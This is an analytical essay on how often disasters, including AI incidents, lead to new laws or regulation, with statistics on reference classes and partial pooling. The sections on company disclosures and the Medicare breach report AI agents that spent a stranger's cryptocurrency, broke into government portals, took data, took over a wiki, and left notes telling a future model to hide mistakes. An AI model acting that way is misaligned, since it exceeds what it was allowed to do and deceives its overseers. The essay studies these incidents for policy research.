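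### How legislators vote after a mass shooting

In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) compared the votes of legislators whose districts had a mass shooting with the votes of colleagues whose districts never did. They used votes on firearm bills from 2011 to 2022 to score 1,864 legislators in six American states from −1 (least supportive of gun control) to 1 (most supportive). The six states had 28 mass shootings.

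In California, which had the most detailed data, a shooting changed a legislator's score by −0.023 on average (95% confidence interval about −0.15 to 0.11). There was also no significant average effect in four of the other five states. The exception was Georgia, which had only one shooting that could be studied.

Scores rose among California legislators generally over the period, so comparing scores before and after a shooting could have made an existing trend look like an effect of the shooting. Chen and Kappelman interviewed five current and former California legislators whose districts had had a shooting. Most said they had responded, for example by introducing a bill, but the voting records showed no corresponding shift. California legislators also did not sponsor more gun bills after a shooting, on average.

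The study is good evidence that a shooting does not usually move the local representative away from their colleagues, but weaker evidence about whether it changes state law. If a shooting made every legislator in the state more supportive of gun control, comparing the local representative with their colleagues would not show the change. And a legislator who already votes with the party on every gun bill has no room to move further toward the party's position.

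### Whether averages hide rare large effects

An average over many disasters could hide a few that transformed policy. Suppose disasters raised the policy score by a full point in one in 20 of the countries that Nohrstedt and colleagues classed as hard hit, and had no effect in the rest. The average gain would be 0.05 points. Scores varied so much for other reasons that a comparison between two groups of about 42 countries would have a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points, too large to detect that gain.

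The averages are compatible with occasional transformations, but not with a high rate of large improvements in general preparedness. If half of the hard-hit countries had gained a full point from their disasters, the average gain would have been 0.5 points, which would have stood out clearly. So many successes could have been hidden only if disasters had also set back policy in many other countries.

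Chen and Kappelman estimate that support for gun control rose significantly after eight of the 28 shootings and fell significantly after nine. These results may not reflect large effects hidden by the average, because each estimate rests on only one or two legislators, whose votes may have shifted for unrelated reasons. The largest effect, a fall of 1.1 points after a 2013 shooting in Hialeah, Florida, comes from a single legislator. To tell whether such shifts are unusual, researchers would need to check how often the scores of one or two randomly chosen legislators move as much without a shooting.

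The evidence is better for differences between groups of countries. In The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?* (2021), the political scientist Lauri Peterson describes a study of 58 countries from 2008 to 2017. He found little general effect of extreme weather on experts' ratings of national climate policy, but strongly democratic countries briefly became more ambitious. In the study of 549 cities, Nohrstedt and colleagues found that larger economic losses led to more measures against the same hazard in countries with high political stability and in countries that hire officials on merit.

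These findings suggest that capable, accountable governments respond more, which fits Kingdon's view that a disaster needs favourable politics to change policy. They may also be false positives. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding an effect in at least one, even if disasters have no effect. A forecaster who wants to use a higher rate for some governments should therefore choose the group before looking at its results, and check that the pattern appears in other data.

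### When concern grows without a disaster

In a 2026 post, *Warning Shots: A Theory*, the AI researcher David Krueger, who founded the organisation Evitable, disputes the assumption, common among people who worry about AI, that governments will do little until an AI system causes a disaster. He writes that concern about AI has grown throughout the more than 15 years he has followed the subject, and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks job losses, incidents less harmful than a disaster, and public statements that draw attention to the danger could each create the political will to act. In his view, people are mostly inattentive or misinformed, and both problems can be fixed without a catastrophe.

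In terms of the formula, Krueger argues that q is high for AI and rising. His evidence is mainly his own experience, and it concerns worry more than law. In Galanis and colleagues' model, worry need not lead to law. Some of the growth he describes may also be a response to smaller AI incidents, in which case it is not purely background change.

If he is right, a forecaster should expect more regulation but attribute less of it to any future disaster. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of changing policy by itself. With a background rate of 20%, the response rate is 36%, so the disaster adds 16 percentage points. If the background rate rises to 60%, the response rate rises to 68%, but the disaster adds only 8 points.

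## Choosing past events to compare with an AI disaster

The estimated chance that an AI disaster would change policy depends on which kinds of past events an analyst counts. Three of 13 large Swiss floods shifted policy, while the American nuclear regulator tightened its requirements after two of three famous accidents. A forecaster would start from 23% if they thought an AI disaster would resemble a flood, but from 67% if they thought it would resemble a nuclear accident.

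### The reference class problem

Choosing which past events to compare with an AI disaster is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many groups, an outcome may be common in one group and rare in another, and the data alone are not enough to determine which group to use. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid is a cyberattack, a blackout, a crime and possibly an act of war.

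Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a standard example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. Ten of the 1,000 were former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% going by all attendees, 10% going by the scouts and 33% going by the Canadians. (The counts happen to clear Alfred. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both. Forecasters rarely get such a clue.)

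Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem also affects the main rivals to frequentism, including versions of the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it was a problem only for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a group. By Hájek's argument, a forecaster who ignores history and guesses at r still faces the problem. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional on a description. The chance of a response given a flood and the chance given a reactor accident are then different numbers, and both can be correct, but the forecaster still has to decide which one to use.

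Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose one model gives a 20% chance of a policy response to each of 100 disasters and another gives 60%. The disasters on which the models disagree form their own reference class, and counting the responses among them will discredit at least one model. Forecasts about the first major AI disaster can be tested on only one event. If these two models were tested that way, a response would favour the second by only 3 to 1, and no response would favour the first by 2 to 1.

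### Forecasting the cost of roads and railways

Project planners have a milder version of the problem. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells a story from Daniel Kahneman, who joined a team writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curriculum development, then recalled how similar teams had fared from the same stage. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

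Kahneman called the expert's second answer the outside view because it was based only on how similar projects had turned out. Flyvbjerg helped turn this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner picks a group of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. For roads, Flyvbjerg had 172 finished projects, 80% of which went over budget by 32% or less. Planners who want an 80% chance of staying within budget on a motorway estimated at £100 million would therefore need to budget £132 million.

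Road planners have many past cases and a single measure, the percentage overspent, and they can soon check their forecasts against new projects. People who forecast government responses have few cases and disagree about what to measure. Flyvbjerg warned that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes.

Even in project planning, the method depends on a good match. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable but mixed results. In one study, the method outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Another study compared fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built, with other kinds of project that were equally novel and complex. A forecaster could likewise compare AI with technologies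 that were just as new to their regulators, even if they worked quite differently.

### How AI could differ from earlier technologies

An AI disaster could be technically unlike any past disaster and still produce a familiar political reaction. Differences between the two matter for r only if they change how voters, companies or governments behave.

Fast progress probably lowers the response rate, because a law has less time to pass before AI systems change too much for it to be useful. If that time is two years, fewer disasters will lead to a useful law than if it is five. A slow law may also cover only outdated systems, which lowers e, the fraction of the risk that a response removes. But fast progress also brings more surprises, and officials may find an unexpected ability more alarming than a familiar one.

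The rate also tends to be lower when a disaster's cause is hard to identify. Investigators can usually trace an oil spill to a ship or a well, but they have not settled the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen that someone designed with the help of AI might carry no sign that AI was involved. The AI company's records might help, unless it had deleted them or the attacker had split the work between several accounts. People may also blame AI without proof. If they wrongly think that AI caused a blackout, the government may regulate AI anyway, which would raise the rate. In other cases they may blame someone else. If a police robot injures a bystander, people might blame the police and the robot's manufacturer rather than the company that trained the AI.

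The economic and military value of AI makes bans less likely. Countries that closed nuclear plants could burn gas or coal instead, but there is no obvious substitute for advanced AI. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting its casualties by up to 30%, and a public that believes this will probably want more robots. AI's value should reduce the rate for safety rules less than the rate for bans, because regulation can also support a valuable industry. Strict regulation of air travel, for example, helps make passengers willing to fly.

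Private companies dominate AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years. Companies can lobby against new laws and keep accidents quiet, both of which lower the rate at which disasters change policy. But a legislature may find it easier to restrict a company than its own army, and a company can withdraw a product in a day. If the coding rule counts voluntary changes by companies, private control could raise the rate.

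International rivalry gives governments a reason not to restrict their own developers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites one account in which the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from other states. Rivalry may therefore make leading countries less likely to restrict themselves but more likely to restrict everyone else.

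Harm from AI can also lead governments to use more AI. After a cyberattack, they may pay for AI tools that find security flaws, and after a pandemic, they may pay for AI that designs vaccines. A broad coding rule would count this spending as a response and raise r. But if the danger comes from advanced AI itself, e for such a response could be zero or negative.

None of these arguments includes a number, and small adjustments add up quickly. Suppose r starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A forecaster who halves the odds for attribution, again for military value and again for rivalry gets 4%. Another who doubles them for three other reasons gets 73%. Both have largely replaced the historical rate with their own judgement. The first may also have counted one consideration twice, since rivalry is a large part of why military value matters.

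### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think past technologies are a good guide to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them. Invention can be sudden, but they expect the other steps to stay slow, especially where mistakes could do serious harm and regulators are watching. After Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

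If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will have time to react to AI, and response rates from other industries should carry over fairly well. Their example of a successful reaction is the response to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, which pause the market when prices move too fast. The case shows that regulators can act on a software-related failure in a valuable industry even when the cause is uncertain. But they chose it to illustrate a successful response, so it can't show how often regulators act.

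Their argument also depends on where the harm comes from. They think most of the risk arises when organisations deploy AI, and organisations adopt new tools slowly. Slow adoption gives governments less protection against disasters such as a criminal using AI to break into a hospital's computers, because the criminal doesn't need to wait for the hospital to adopt it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, draws lessons for lawmakers from the history of the early internet, consumer products and energy policy. One lesson is to use companies' expertise but verify their safety claims independently. This advice is about which rules work, so it helps more with estimating e than r.

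### Using several classes at once

Kidd's two comparisons were events that could have warned people of something worse. He treated COVID-19 as a possible warning about weaponised pandemics and Hiroshima as one about nuclear winter. In this respect they resemble an AI warning shot more closely than a flood does. But with two cases, the response rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and Kidd did not estimate one.

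His further questions are mainly about the kind of response a disaster produces. He asked whether the risk from pandemics had fallen since COVID-19, and whether events like Hiroshima lead by default to strategic deterrence programmes. If governments react to a frightening AI system by racing to build their own, r could be close to 100% while the danger grows.

A forecaster can also average the estimates from several classes. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this for a different question, the chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction. The table gives the averages over 50 years. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, while the geometric mean multiplies the odds together and takes a root, so very low estimates pull it down much further.

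| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species appeared | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Weighted average of all classes | 3.8% | 0.03% |

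Freitas-Groff began with equal weights, reduced them for measures that largely repeated each other, and then adjusted some by intuition. The comparison with other species received the most weight. The choice between the two kinds of average changes the final answer by a factor of more than 100.

Averaging should work better for response rates, which are rarely so close to zero. Suppose three classes of disaster have response rates of 60%, 25% and 5%, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is 38.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 33%. The weights matter more than the type of average here, since reversing them lowers the arithmetic mean to 22%.

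In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that choosing a reference class "comes down to the analyst's intuition". They accept that this is always true to some degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough for setting prices. But they reject using past events to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, because they think no reference class is close enough to be useful. They also argue that governments owe the public an explanation for costly policies, and that a guess expressed as a percentage does not provide one.

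Narayanan and Kapoor quote an opposing view from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed likely to do so in 2015. Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. They reply that even events like a Greek exit are far less unusual than extinction from AI.

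Freitas-Groff had already responded to a related complaint, that each side picks the classes that suit it, a practice critics call "reference-class tennis". He wrote that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Most of the higher estimates in his table come from comparing AI with a new species or with earlier inventions. Someone who rejects both comparisons has a reason for a lower estimate that other people can examine.

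Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using past accidents to forecast extinction from AI is weaker for the response rate, r. They say that a forecast is accurate to the extent that the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the old ones, and that past accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. But r depends on how legislators and officials behave after a disaster, and the record contains many examples of that. The objection still applies to a disaster so large that ordinary politics stops working.

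### Nuclear weapons as a single precedent

Nuclear technology is the most prominent comparison in writing on AI governance. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. These works list many differences between the two technologies, including the speed of AI development, the role of private industry and the difficulty of inspecting software. They also note that Hiroshima produced broad agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, and that there is no such agreement about AI.

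Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because scholars often use it in ways that do not require close similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and cite bold early proposals to justify considering equally bold ones for AI. These uses neither require nor can provide an estimate of how often disasters change policy.

The works Hatz reviews also acknowledge the main statistical weakness. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts at international control, call it the n=1 problem. The world discovered nuclear weapons only once, so 43 works about them still cover only one case. If a forecaster counts the outcome as a policy response, the rate is 1 out of 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%.

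Splitting nuclear history into several episodes adds little independent evidence. The failure of the Baruch Plan, the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty all involved the same superpowers and the same weapons, and earlier episodes affected later ones. Choosing one episode is no better, because the forecast then depends on whether it is the Baruch Plan, which failed, or the treaty, which had some success. Civilian reactor accidents are a separate group with more cases, but they concern a different kind of decision.

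### Listing conditions instead of calculating a rate

Some researchers ask what conditions an event must meet to change policy, which avoids having to choose a class of past events. One group, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, has proposed eight conditions for an AI warning shot.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen |
| Timely | It happens while governments can still prevent something worse |
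| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people |
| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short period |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development |
| Available response | Well-placed advocates have a workable policy ready |

Several of these conditions overlap with Birkland's definition of a focusing event and Kingdon's account of policy windows, but the list is still useful because it separates features that people often confuse. Two cyberattacks show that whether an event is visceral doesn't depend only on the technical damage. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people abroad outside the security community took much notice. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's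 controls, but the company stopped pumping and drivers across the region rushed to buy petrol.

The group graded possible AI disasters against every condition except the last, which depends more on advocates than on the event. A pandemic would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never connect it to AI, and people might want more AI to fight it. An attack on infrastructure would be easier to attribute, but after years of warnings it might not surprise anyone. The group concluded that there may well never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response.

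The argument is plausible, but past cases can test only a small part of it. Eight yes-or-no conditions make 2⁸, or 256, combinations. Even if 36 past disasters all had different combinations, they would cover only 14% of the total. Every past disaster also meets the first condition, because it happened, so comparing them cannot show what difference that condition makes.

An analyst can reduce the number of cases needed by assuming that each condition raises or lowers the odds of a response by a fixed factor, whatever the other conditions are. The analyst then has to estimate eight effects instead of 256 separate rates. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten responses per effect, or 80 in all. At the Swiss rate of 23%, getting that many responses would take about 350 disasters. The assumption may also be wrong, since a ready proposal might matter only if there is a backlash.

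If all eight conditions are necessary, a response can't be more likely than all eight being met. If the conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is 17%. But if the same events tend to meet all of them, that chance could be as high as 80%. A long list of requirements can therefore make a response look less likely than it is, particularly if some of them are helpful but not necessary.

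Backlash is the hardest condition to code fairly. An analyst who looks for signs of it in the months after a disaster will find them most easily where a new law followed, and so conclude that backlash predicts laws. To avoid this, the analyst could use only opinion polls from the first few weeks, before legislators have acted.

### Similarity, sample size and partial pooling

The cases in a narrow class of past events are more relevant, but there are fewer of them. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate when the researchers matched projects on more characteristics, but less reliable because fewer projects matched.

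A broad class of past disasters can give a better estimate than a narrow one, even if it is biased. Suppose the true response rate for AI disasters is 35%. A broad class of 100 disasters of all kinds has a true rate of 20%, which is 15 percentage points too low. Combined with a sampling error of about 4 points, this bias gives a typical error of about 16 points. A narrow class of six closely matched disasters has the right rate on average, but with so few cases its typical error is about 19 points. The narrow class would need about ten cases to be more accurate than the broad one.

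A forecaster does not have to choose one or the other. Partial pooling estimates a rate for each class but pulls it towards the average of all classes, and pulls hardest where there are few cases. In a simple version,

pooled rate = (k + m × average rate) / (n + m)

where k is the number of responses in the class, n is the number of events in it, and m is how many events' worth of weight the average receives. In the invented example below, the average across many classes is 20% and m is 10.

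| Class | Responses | Own rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical spills | 30 of 60 | 50% | 46% |
| Rail crashes | 2 of 3 | 67% | 31% |
| Dam failures | 0 of 4 | 0% | 14% |
| AI disasters | None yet | None | 20% |

The rate for chemical spills hardly changes because it is based on 60 events. The rate for rail crashes falls by more than half because it is based on only three, and two responses out of three could easily be luck.

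The value of m should depend on how much the classes really differ. If s is the standard deviation of their true rates, a measure of how widely they are spread, then

m = average rate × (1 − average rate) / s² − 1

With an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, m is about 10. If the standard deviation is 20 points, m is only 3, because one class's rate is weaker evidence about the others when classes differ widely. The pooled rate for rail crashes then rises to 43%.

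For a class with no cases, the method gives the overall average and a measure of how wrong it could be. In the example, the 95% range for AI disasters runs from about 3% to 48%. That is too wide for a confident forecast, but it makes a response rate of 80% look unlikely. The range assumes that AI is no more unusual than the other classes. If rivalry or military value sets AI apart, the range should be wider or shifted.

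Another option is to give more weight to past events that resemble the expected one. Cantarelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which this produced better forecasts than regression, a standard statistical method. But unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If four of 20 disasters get full weight and the other 16 get a quarter each, the estimate is about as precise as one from 13 equally weighted disasters. An analyst could also choose weights that produce a preferred answer, so someone who does not know which disasters changed policy should set them.

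## Estimating a response rate from AI incidents so far

AI incidents should resemble a future AI disaster more closely than floods or reactor accidents do, and public databases now record hundreds of them a year. But dividing new laws by recorded incidents would give an unreliable rate, because the databases rely heavily on news reports. A safer method is to choose a few incidents by a fixed rule and look up what governments did after each. In the example below, the response rate for six incidents ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on what counts as a response.

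### How two databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reports that volunteers and editors submit. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot's own safeguard worked. Editors normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, and file a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone as an "issue". The harm need not be severe, and even a court filing that someone later corrected may qualify.

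The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated alternative, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident has led to harm, including violations of labour or intellectual property rights, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm.

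The OECD monitor records far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). AI News reports that the OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. If ten incidents in a year led to new laws, the response rate would be 2.8% with a total of 362 incidents, but 0.3% with a total of 3,600, or 300 a month.

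Changes in these totals are also a poor guide to changes in harm. The AI Incident Database added 148 records between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026) explains that some of them, including a cluster from Kosovo, were added because of which older reports the editors were working through. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) found that the OECD monitor's count rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. But the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is relabelling older events, so the drop from 844 to 435 does not show that incidents became rarer.

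Aviation has official investigators who establish what happened in a crash. AI incident databases have no equivalent and depend mainly on the press, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They warn researchers that it is not "a comprehensive denominator for risk rates".

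A government's response can make an incident more likely to enter a database. The AI Incident Database's editors prefer to base a record on a primary document, such as a regulator's notice, a recall or an official investigation. If officials ignored an incident, the only source may be a story in a local paper. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, after which it is likely to treat new articles as a separate event. An incident that leads to hearings months later could appear more than once, unless the monitor's check for similar events catches the repeat. Both practices would push the selection ratio, s, above 1, though it is not clear how far.

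### Company disclosures and failed safety claims

AI companies know about incidents that never reach the press. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency, and in another, a model in training left notes telling its future self to conceal mistakes. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude the notes because they had no consequences outside the company.

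OpenAI decides which cases to publish. Its reporting framework is voluntary, as Forlini (2026) noted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* when the first six cases appeared. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had earlier chosen not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki, because the case was similar to ones it had already shared. Outside researchers published it instead. Leaving out repeats makes sense in a catalogue of the ways agents misbehave, but it means the catalogue can't be used to count incidents.

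Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition of an incident that covers events whether or not they cause harm or get press coverage. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose a national security risk. One claim might be that the system can't help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Any later event that weakened a claim would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

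Ortega's proposal would capture near misses and give every developer the same reporting duty. But the number of incidents would depend on what each developer had claimed, because a cautious claim is harder to weaken than a bold one. The proposal also covers only systems that the public can use, so it would miss misbehaviour by a company's internal models. And if a report stays between the developer and the agency, the incident does not meet Birkland's condition that the public and policymakers learn of it together. Researchers could use the reports to estimate how often safety claims fail, but would need other evidence to estimate how often a public shock changes policy.

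### A rule for choosing incidents

To estimate r, an analyst needs incidents large and public enough to be potential focusing events. Suppose an incident qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

- It became public between January 2023 and November 2026.
- The harm would probably not have happened in the same way without an AI system.
- It killed or seriously injured someone, cost its victims at least $10 million, or interfered with an election or a public body's computers.
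- News outlets in more than one country reported it within about a week of its becoming public.

Incidents of the same kind in the same country count as one if they became public less than a year apart. None of these conditions involves what a government did.

The rule excludes the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the victim was a private firm and the known losses were not very large. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that the breach and others like it fuelled calls for mandatory safety testing. Loosening the rule to include the breach because it was influential would be selection on the outcome.

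Applying the rule in full would mean checking more than a thousand database records. The MIT AI Risk Repository might shorten this work, because it includes severity scores that a language model assigned to every incident in the AI Incident Database. The eight incidents below satisfy the rule, but they are among the better known, so the list probably still over-represents incidents that drew a response. Writing the rule down first also helps less here than in an obscure field, because anyone who follows AI news already knows how some of these cases ended.

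The table shows what governments in the same country did within a year of each incident becoming public.

| Incident | Became public | Bill | Agency action | New law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide of a Belgian man after weeks of talking to a chatbot | March 2023 | None known | None known | None known |
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco | October 2023 | Yes | Permits suspended | State law |
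| Industrial robot kills a worker in South Korea | November 2023 | None known | Police investigation | None known |
| Robocall imitates President Biden's voice in New Hampshire | January 2024 | Yes | Federal ruling | State law |
| Fake video call costs a company in Hong Kong about $25 million | February 2024 | None known | Police investigation | None known |
| Suicide of a Florida teenager who used a companion chatbot | October 2024 | Yes | Federal inquiry | State law |
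| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | September 2026 | Too early | Review | Too early |
| OpenAI agent takes hospital data from an unnamed government's website | October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the first six incidents are old enough to code. OpenAI did not name the website in the last row, so an analyst doesn't know which government's actions to look up.

Regulators acted quickly in two cases. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. Eighteen days after the New Hampshire call urged people not to vote in the state's primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover voices made with AI. After the Florida death, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about how their chatbots affect children, but did not require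 them to change their products.

The laws took longer, and the first two might have passed without the incidents. In September 2024 California passed a law that lets police issue notices to the manufacturers of driverless cars that break traffic rules, but people had complained that police lacked this power before the Cruise crash. New Hampshire passed laws on deepfakes in the summer of 2024, but legislators had filed the bills before the robocall. The link between incident and law is clearest in the Florida case. The teenager's mother sued the chatbot's maker in October 2024, and a California senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots three months later. The mother campaigned for the bill, which became law in October 2025.

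### How the rate depends on the definition

| Definition of a response within a year | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone takes concrete action because of the incident | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| A public agency investigates or acts | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| A legislator introduces a bill | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Any national or state law passes | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| A law passes in the state or country where the harm happened | 2 of 6 | 33% |
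| A regulator restricts a company or extends a rule to AI | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| A law passes that had no earlier push behind it | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| A nationwide law passes | 0 of 6 | 0% |

The first row uses the AI Incident Database's definition of an "incident response", which includes corrections by companies. The Belgian case counts because the chatbot's maker added a warning for users who mention suicide. The figure in the second row is high partly because police investigate most workplace deaths and large frauds, whether or not they involve AI.

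Even for a single definition, six incidents say little. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 6 runs from 12% to 88%.

All three incidents that were followed by a new law happened in the United States. This may have more to do with the number of American legislatures than with the incidents themselves. If each of the 50 states had a 2% chance of passing a law on some AI topic in a given year without any incident, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. American responses are also easier to find in English-language searches, so "none known" is weaker evidence that there was no response in Belgium, South Korea or Hong Kong.

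The rate also depends on the starting date. The Florida teenager died in February 2024, but few people heard of the case until the lawsuit. California's law came just under a year after the lawsuit and about 20 months after the death, so counting from the death would cut the rate for "any national or state law" from 50% to 33%. Counting from publicity fits the definition of a focusing event better, since governments can't respond to events they haven't heard about.

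### The Medicare breach

The Medicare portal breach shows how much an incident's coding can depend on when the analyst looks at it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

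OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tips. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

Once the breach was public, the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator to enforce new legal standards with financial penalties. Companies would have to manage serious risks and quickly tell the government about incidents such as misaligned behaviour, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026). Albanese also accepted all the review's recommendations, including possible changes to criminal law.

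An analyst who coded the case in early October would have found little more than a review, and by early December a detailed plan but no law, since the government expects to introduce its legislation in 2027. The case will count as a law within a year if parliament passes the bill by September 2027, but as a failure if the bill takes a few months longer, even though the government will have done what it said it would.

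The breach may also not be the only cause of the plan. The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) reports that the government was already taking a harder line on AI before the breach became public. Information Age says the incident gave the government "more fuel" for legislation, which suggests that it strengthened an existing plan. However, the reporting requirement closely matches OpenAI's delay in telling the government, so a coder could reasonably attribute that requirement to the breach, but not the regulator as a whole.

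### Why recent incidents lower the rate

Incidents from 2026 have had little time to lead to laws, so coding them as "no" makes r too low, just as ending the list of Swiss floods in 1989 would have done. The bias grows as incidents become more frequent, because recent incidents then make up a larger share of the list.

Excluding recent incidents avoids this bias but discards those that involve the most capable systems. The six incidents in the sample that are old enough to code involved chatbots, a car, a factory robot, and fake voices and faces. None involved an agent breaking into a computer system on its own, which would be closer to the warning shots that Carlsmith describes. The problem is smaller for agency actions, because regulators can act within weeks. An analyst could therefore set a three-month deadline for agency action and include most 2026 incidents, while waiting longer to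 estimate the rate for laws.

### Bills with several triggers and laws with none

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none was law, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. They were Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Counting only introduced bills would exclude the SAFE AI Act, although it may matter more than many bills that legislators introduce and then forget.

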